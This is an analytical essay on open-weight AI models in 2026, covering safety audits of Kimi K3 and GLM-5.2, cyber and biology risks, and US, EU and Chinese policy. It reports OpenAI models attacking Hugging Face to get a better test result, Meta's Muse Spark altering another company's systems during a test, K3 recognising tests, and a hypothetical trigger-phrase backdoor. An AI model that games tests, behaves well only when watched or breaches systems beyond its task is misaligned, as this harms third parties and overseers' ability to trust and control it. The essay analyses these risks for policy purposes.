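Safeguards hardly hindered any of these models. K3's did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint test. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks it was given in hacking or dual-use biology, which is research that could help with either medicine or weapons. The comparison with closed models is partly one of policy, because AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure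 their full ability. Stronger refusals in an open model would be of limited help, since people with the weights can remove its safeguards.

Testing for censorship is also difficult, because the company hosting a model can affect the model's answers. Anzen Research, which audited K3, cautions that some of its results on refusals and knowledge reflect the host as well as the model. If a hosted Chinese model avoids a question about Chinese politics, the host may have filtered the question or the developer may have trained the model to avoid it. With open weights, researchers can find out by running the model without the host's filter. They can also retrain it, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1.

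Hidden behaviour is harder to rule out. Anzen found that K3 almost always recognised when someone was testing it, even when it showed no misalignment (behaviour that goes against what its developers or users intend). A model that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests. A developer could also train a model to write insecure code whenever it sees a particular phrase, and nobody would discover this by reading the trillions of numbers that make up its weights. Open weights let outsiders run many more tests and study the model's internal calculations, but a clean result does not prove that nothing is hidden.

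### What a lag buys defenders

When a closed model becomes able to find a new kind of flaw, defenders with access to it can look for such flaws before a model with the same ability is available for anyone to download. AISI estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber security, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The range reflects two kinds of test. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from February on short tasks but only one from the previous November on the simulated network. In October, a newer Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

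Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders fix 5% of the remaining flaws each week. About 26% of the flaws would be left after 26 weeks, and about 51% after 13 weeks. Halving the lag from 26 weeks to 13 would therefore nearly double the number of unfixed flaws when an equally capable open model arrives.

Defenders seem to be using the time. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month, and that in early November experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The attacks that the NCSC reported three weeks later mostly exploited familiar weaknesses that organisations had not fixed.

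But a fix protects only people who install it, and attackers can use it to find the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 per exploit. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Software companies can reduce this danger by shipping fixes faster, whether or not the lag between closed and open models changes. That lag also gives no protection against attackers who already have access to a closed model, and it does little for defenders without that access.

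The next open models could be much more dangerous. On 1 December the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, which had no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. If open models stay six to seven months behind, one could do the same by June or July 2027. But AISI warns that its past measurements do not predict how quickly open models will match the largest recent jumps in ability.

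The letter is right that cyber defenders need capable models they can run themselves, but the evidence from 2026 does not support the idea that broad access already helps them more than it helps attackers. Withholding open weights would probably have prevented some of the autumn's attacks, though many attackers had other tools and their victims had neglected basic precautions.

### Biology

A few months' warning helps much less in biology than in software. A software company can sometimes send out a fix within days, but Amodei expects a defense against an engineered virus to take several years even in the best case. If an open model gave many people the ability to make such a virus six months after a closed model first had it, there would not be time to develop, manufacture and distribute a vaccine.

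There is less evidence about biology than about hacking. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, but the joint British and American test of K3 covered only cyber security. A high test score does not mean a person could make a weapon, because they might still need laboratory skills that are hard to learn from text, or materials that suppliers refuse to sell. Amodei's argument depends on models overcoming most of these obstacles, and the published tests of open models do not show that they can.

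Even so, his argument for caution is stronger here than in cyber security, because a mistaken release could contribute to a pandemic. Developers may eventually be able to reduce the danger by changing what a model learns. Amodei mentions joint research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules as one possible way to make open weights safer.

### Loss of control

The clearest case of a model escaping its developer's control in 2026 involved closed models. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face to get a better result on a test. Nobody had told them to, and OpenAI had not isolated them well enough to stop them. Keeping the weights secret did not contain the models, though publishing the weights would not have made them less likely to cheat.

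Openness matters more after something has gone wrong. OpenAI was able to deactivate and encrypt its prototype after the breach because it controlled every copy. If a published model behaved in the same way, each person running it would have to notice the problem and stop it. A model's behavior also depends on how users set it up. Anzen found that K3's rate of misalignment varied several-fold between two configurations, so a reassuring test of one configuration is weak evidence about the thousands that users may create.

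Outside researchers, on the other hand, can study a published model without the developer's permission. One AISI team's safety research depends partly on access to weights, and Anzen published the logs and settings of its K3 audit so others could check them. Outsiders had no comparable way to examine OpenAI's prototype before it attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to assess the models' behaviour, but only after the breach.

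## What governments did in 2026

For much of 2026, American officials argued about whether to test AI models before release and whether to keep Chinese models out of American companies. By early December they had tightened the rules on chips and ordered DeepSeek off civilian agencies' computers, but had not restricted private companies' use of Chinese open-weight models.

### January to June: chips and closed models

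On 15 January the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, relaxed its policy on selling China chips such as Nvidia's H200. It stopped presuming that it would refuse licences and began judging applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) capped shipments of each chip to China and Macau at half the number shipped to US users. If Nvidia shipped a million H200s at home, up to 500,000 could go to China, ten times the stock that Patel and colleagues attributed to DeepSeek and its parent company.

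On 31 May BIS confirmed that exporters also needed a licence to supply Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

Twelve days later, the department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner, even one inside the United States, could use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, both closed American models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all its customers, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). A single letter to Anthropic was enough to cut off users worldwide, but a letter to Moonshot could not do the same to Kimi K3, because other people hold copies of the model.

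The US government had tried to control the export of model weights before. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of certain closed models, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the rule exempted weights anyone could already download. That May, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

Testing before release was also gaining support. In June Anthropic proposed letting the government block frontier models that failed independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. Others wanted federal agencies to approve models in advance.

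### July: talk of a ban

Both sides of this argument found support in Kimi K3. On 17 July David Sacks, an AI investor who advises the White House, wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centres and the push for advance approval. By contrast, officials worried about China were considering options that included regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises an Axios report of 20 July. These measures would discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning the models.

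Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. Axios noted that the government did not yet have detailed safety standards for American models. Bessent also said sanctions were "on the table" if Chinese companies had stolen intellectual property through distillation (quoted in Lawfare). Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said his agency regarded Chinese distillation as a form of intellectual property theft.

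### The industry letter

The letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* appeared on 24 July, during this discussion. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Microsoft organised it. Besides making claims about security, the letter argues that open weights let a business choose a cheap model for simple work and keep control of its own data. It asks the government to pay for shared datasets and testing tools, help start-ups and researchers get computing power, and avoid "premature restrictions". It also defends distillation as a common technique, while accepting that the law should deal with unlawful copying from closed models.

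The letter began with 25 signatories. Willison counted 235 on 2 August, and Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, reported more than 270 a day later. The count slightly overstates the breadth of support because GitHub, for example, signed separately from its owner, Microsoft.

Most signatories had something to gain. Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Dell sell the hardware that runs open models, and Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent it out. Fireworks AI and Together AI host open models for customers, Mistral and Reflection develop them, and Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups that use them. The longer list in Microsoft's copy of the letter also includes ordinary buyers of AI, such as Uber, Siemens and DoorDash, which would benefit from lower prices. DoorDash had a more specific interest because Congress was investigating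 its use of Kimi.

Google and OpenAI signed over the first weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, even though both sell mostly closed models. Neither gave a reason in that report, but they gave up little by signing, since the letter doesn't call for companies to publish their best models. Both already had open-weight families, Gemma and gpt-oss, that broad restrictions might affect, and Google also rents out computing power. OpenAI may also have wanted to distance itself from Dean Ball's post, though this is a guess.

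Anthropic did not sign the letter. In the company's statement explaining why, Dario Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its points about access, competition and customers' control. He objected mainly to its claim that openness favours defenders. Anthropic also had a commercial reason not to sign, because it depends on selling access to closed models.

A company's commercial interest is a good reason to look for independent evidence, but not to dismiss its arguments. Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, complained in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that self-interest had made the debate shallow. He included academics like himself, who need open models for their research. But he added that the security arguments for closed models "are not invalid", and that supporters of open models had not explained who would pay for training.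 Amodei's claim that nobody can withdraw published weights, for instance, is true, and his rivals' letter concedes it, but his claim about attackers and defenders needs much more checking.

On 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a second letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. Scott argues that the two letters are compatible and would together produce a two-tier industry, in which open models spread through the economy while a few companies help write the rules for the frontier. Someone could sensibly support both letters, but Scott is right that neither would do much to reduce those companies' power.

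### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Sacks wanted

Anthropic said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Amodei argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but would not make anyone safer, because criminals and foreign armies would ignore such a ban. He asked for stricter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. He acknowledged that the tests would work only if China took part, and thought it might cooperate at least on preventing biological weapons.

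OpenAI was vaguer. A spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly and give cyber defenders the strongest tools. The company did not say how open models would fit into this framework. In Massachusetts, Anthropic backed a bill that would require independent tests every six months and public reports, and would allow the state's attorney general to sue. OpenAI later endorsed a version without these provisions.

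Sacks told Axios that the danger was "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture". Compulsory tests can favour large companies. If testing cost $10 million per model, it would add a third of one per cent to the cost of a $3 billion training run but double the cost of a $10 million one. The exemption for weaker models would remove most of this problem if officials set the threshold sensibly and raised it as ordinary models improved.

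The charge only partly fits Anthropic's proposals. The tests would also apply to Anthropic, and it rejected the measure that would most directly have kept Chinese competitors out of its market. But chip controls and action against distillation would both slow its Chinese rivals. Independent laboratories can help check the charge by testing for the dangers a company cites when it asks for a rule. The joint British and American test of K3 found real hacking ability, though well below that of the best closed models.

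### August to December

The US government's new review of frontier models started in August. According to Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, it was voluntary, the White House did not plan to publish the details, and open-weight models from American companies were reportedly exempt. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, understood the exemption to cover Chinese models too, and partly credited lobbying by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. They had campaigned against export controls and other restrictions on Chinese models, and MacCarthy thought the campaign "overshot its mark" by also sparing open models from safety review.

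MacCarthy used Meta to show how odd the result was. Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, had accessed and altered another company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy saw no reason why that should exempt it from the same scrutiny. This seems right, since publication makes mistakes harder to correct. He also doubted that the review was really voluntary, because the government could threaten uncooperative companies with export controls, and Anthropic's experience in June had made that threat credible.

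On 20 October the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order telling civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they had, including other companies' products built on DeepSeek. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the order was dated 24 July, the same day as the industry letter, and agencies could request exceptions. Congress had already barred DeepSeek from intelligence agencies' systems, in a section of the annual defence act that AGORA summarises in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*.

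Private businesses and individuals could still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Agencies could still use other Chinese models. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, has a bill that would extend the ban to all models from countries the law treats as foreign adversaries, but it had not passed when the Select Committee on the CCP published *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

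A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on November 19 is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they cannot import. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. That is about 760 Nvidia H100s, which score about 15,800 each. DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.788 million chip-hours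 on similar chips, and 760 of them could repeat that run in about five months. The rule would therefore still allow a training run of that size, though K3 is a much larger model.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying American companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule formally repealed the 2025 controls on closed models' weights.

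The next day, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House committee on homeland security, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares the models with Huawei telecoms equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. The comparison fits a company that has retrained a model and built a product around it better than one that rents a model through a marketplace, where switching can take one line of code.

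The 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, a record of which models a product contains, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

### Comparing the instruments

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Main aim | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on use | American users and hosts | Less dependence on China | Renamed copies and foreign hosts |
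| Trade blacklisting | Companies that supply the listed developer | Punishment and pressure | Downloading weights that are already public |
| Official warnings | Nobody | Fewer businesses choosing Chinese models | Ignoring them |
| Tax on tokens | Companies that sell answers | Revenue, or protection from cheap rivals | Running the model privately |
| Chip controls | Chip sellers and data centres | Slower training in China | Smuggling, renting below the threshold, Chinese chips |
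| Pre-release tests | Developers | Less misuse and fewer accidents | Publishing from another country |
| Subsidies | Nobody | A better American alternative | Rivals can download the results |

A ban on use would mostly affect people who obey the law. MacCarthy argues that it could still reach criminals, because they need a site such as Hugging Face to download a model or a cloud company to run it. His argument is more plausible for K3 than for a small model that fits on a laptop. A ban would also have to cover products built on Chinese models, such as the coding tool Cursor, whose Composer 2 model is based on Kimi. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

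Trade blacklisting means putting a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which mainly restricts what others may supply to it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that officials had listed no Chinese laboratory over distillation by mid-October 2026. According to the House investigation, Z.ai is on the list under its older name, Zhipu. Hugging Face still used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in at Hugging Face itself. A listing can cut a developer off from American chips and make lawyers nervous, but it does not by itself keep its models out of the United States.

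A flat tax on tokens would raise the prices of cheap models by a much larger percentage than those of expensive ones. OpenRouter's customers paid an average of 14 cents per million tokens in late November. A tax of 10 cents per million would raise that by 71%, but would add only 1% to the $10 that OpenAI charged in October for a million output tokens from GPT-6.1 Sol. It would protect expensive closed models from cheap open ones, whatever the government intended. A tax on the value of sales would avoid this. Developers could also reduce what they owe under a flat tax by dividing text into fewer, longer tokens.

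Chip controls make training harder, so they can slow a Chinese developer whether or not it publishes its weights. They best address Amodei's main fear, that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and keep it secret. Their weak point is enforcement. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), an opinion piece from early December, alleges that $10 billion worth of restricted chips reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that his company had broken no trade laws. Under the November rule, a Chinese company could also rent less than the threshold from each of several unlinked data centres. Truth on the Market wants to drop export controls that don't achieve their purpose and impose serious costs, but imperfect controls can still make training slower and more expensive.

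Testing models before release comes closest to addressing dangerous capabilities directly. A test of an open model is useful only if it measures what the model can do without its safeguards, since users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can defeat closed models' safeguards too, but a closed developer can at least cancel their accounts. He also accepts that tests need a ban on models that fail, which would be hard to enforce. An American test cannot stop Moonshot from publishing a model in China, so the American and Chinese governments would have to agree on common limits. They planned to begin talks on AI safety in September.

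Subsidies restrict nobody and give businesses a reason to choose American models. Restrictions on American open models would instead send users around the world to Chinese ones, according to an article in Just Security. The main risk of a subsidy is that the government pays Nvidia or Meta for models they would have published anyway.

### Whether Ball's forecast came true

In July Ball predicted that the government would make using Chinese models legally risky to discourage American companies from doing so. Three days later Axios reported that officials were considering warnings of this kind. Ball had recently worked in the White House, so he may have already known about these plans.

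Officials did discourage the use of Chinese models. Intelligence and security agencies named six Chinese developers in their September advisory on distillation, DHS removed DeepSeek from civilian agencies, and the House chairmen criticised Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's developer by name. In November the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing whether to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report. Airbnb's response suggests that publicity has some effect. The company said that its AI ran "overwhelmingly on US-origin models", and that the few Chinese models it used ran only through approved American providers.

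Officials had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company over its models by 20 November, and it was unclear whether the disclosure plan would go ahead. The government was also inconsistent in its own use of Chinese models. Reuters had found a federal website that used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations. The three most popular models on OpenRouter in October were Chinese, so the warnings had not driven customers away there, although cautious large companies may behave differently.

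### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act treats some open models more leniently than closed ones. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must provide for regulators and business customers. It must still summarise its training data and have a policy on copyright. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes once training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. At the usual estimate of six operations per active weight for each token, a model with K3's 104 billion active weights would reach that threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens. Marin 535B, with 23 billion active weights and 18 trillion tokens, would reach about a quarter of it. K3's revenue limits would probably disqualify it from the exemption anyway.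 *Beyond the Binary*, from a think tank in Brussels, argues that existing rules are poorly suited to models that nobody can recall after release.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and require security assessments for those that could influence public opinion. They don't specifically regulate the publication of weights. The House investigation treats the State Council's support for open source as part of a plan to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. It also quotes researchers at a state academy who recommended combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", though researchers' advice is weaker evidence of policy than an official order. Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If it did, Moonshot might be unable to publish Kimi K3's successors abroad,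 but foreign users could keep running the versions they had already downloaded.
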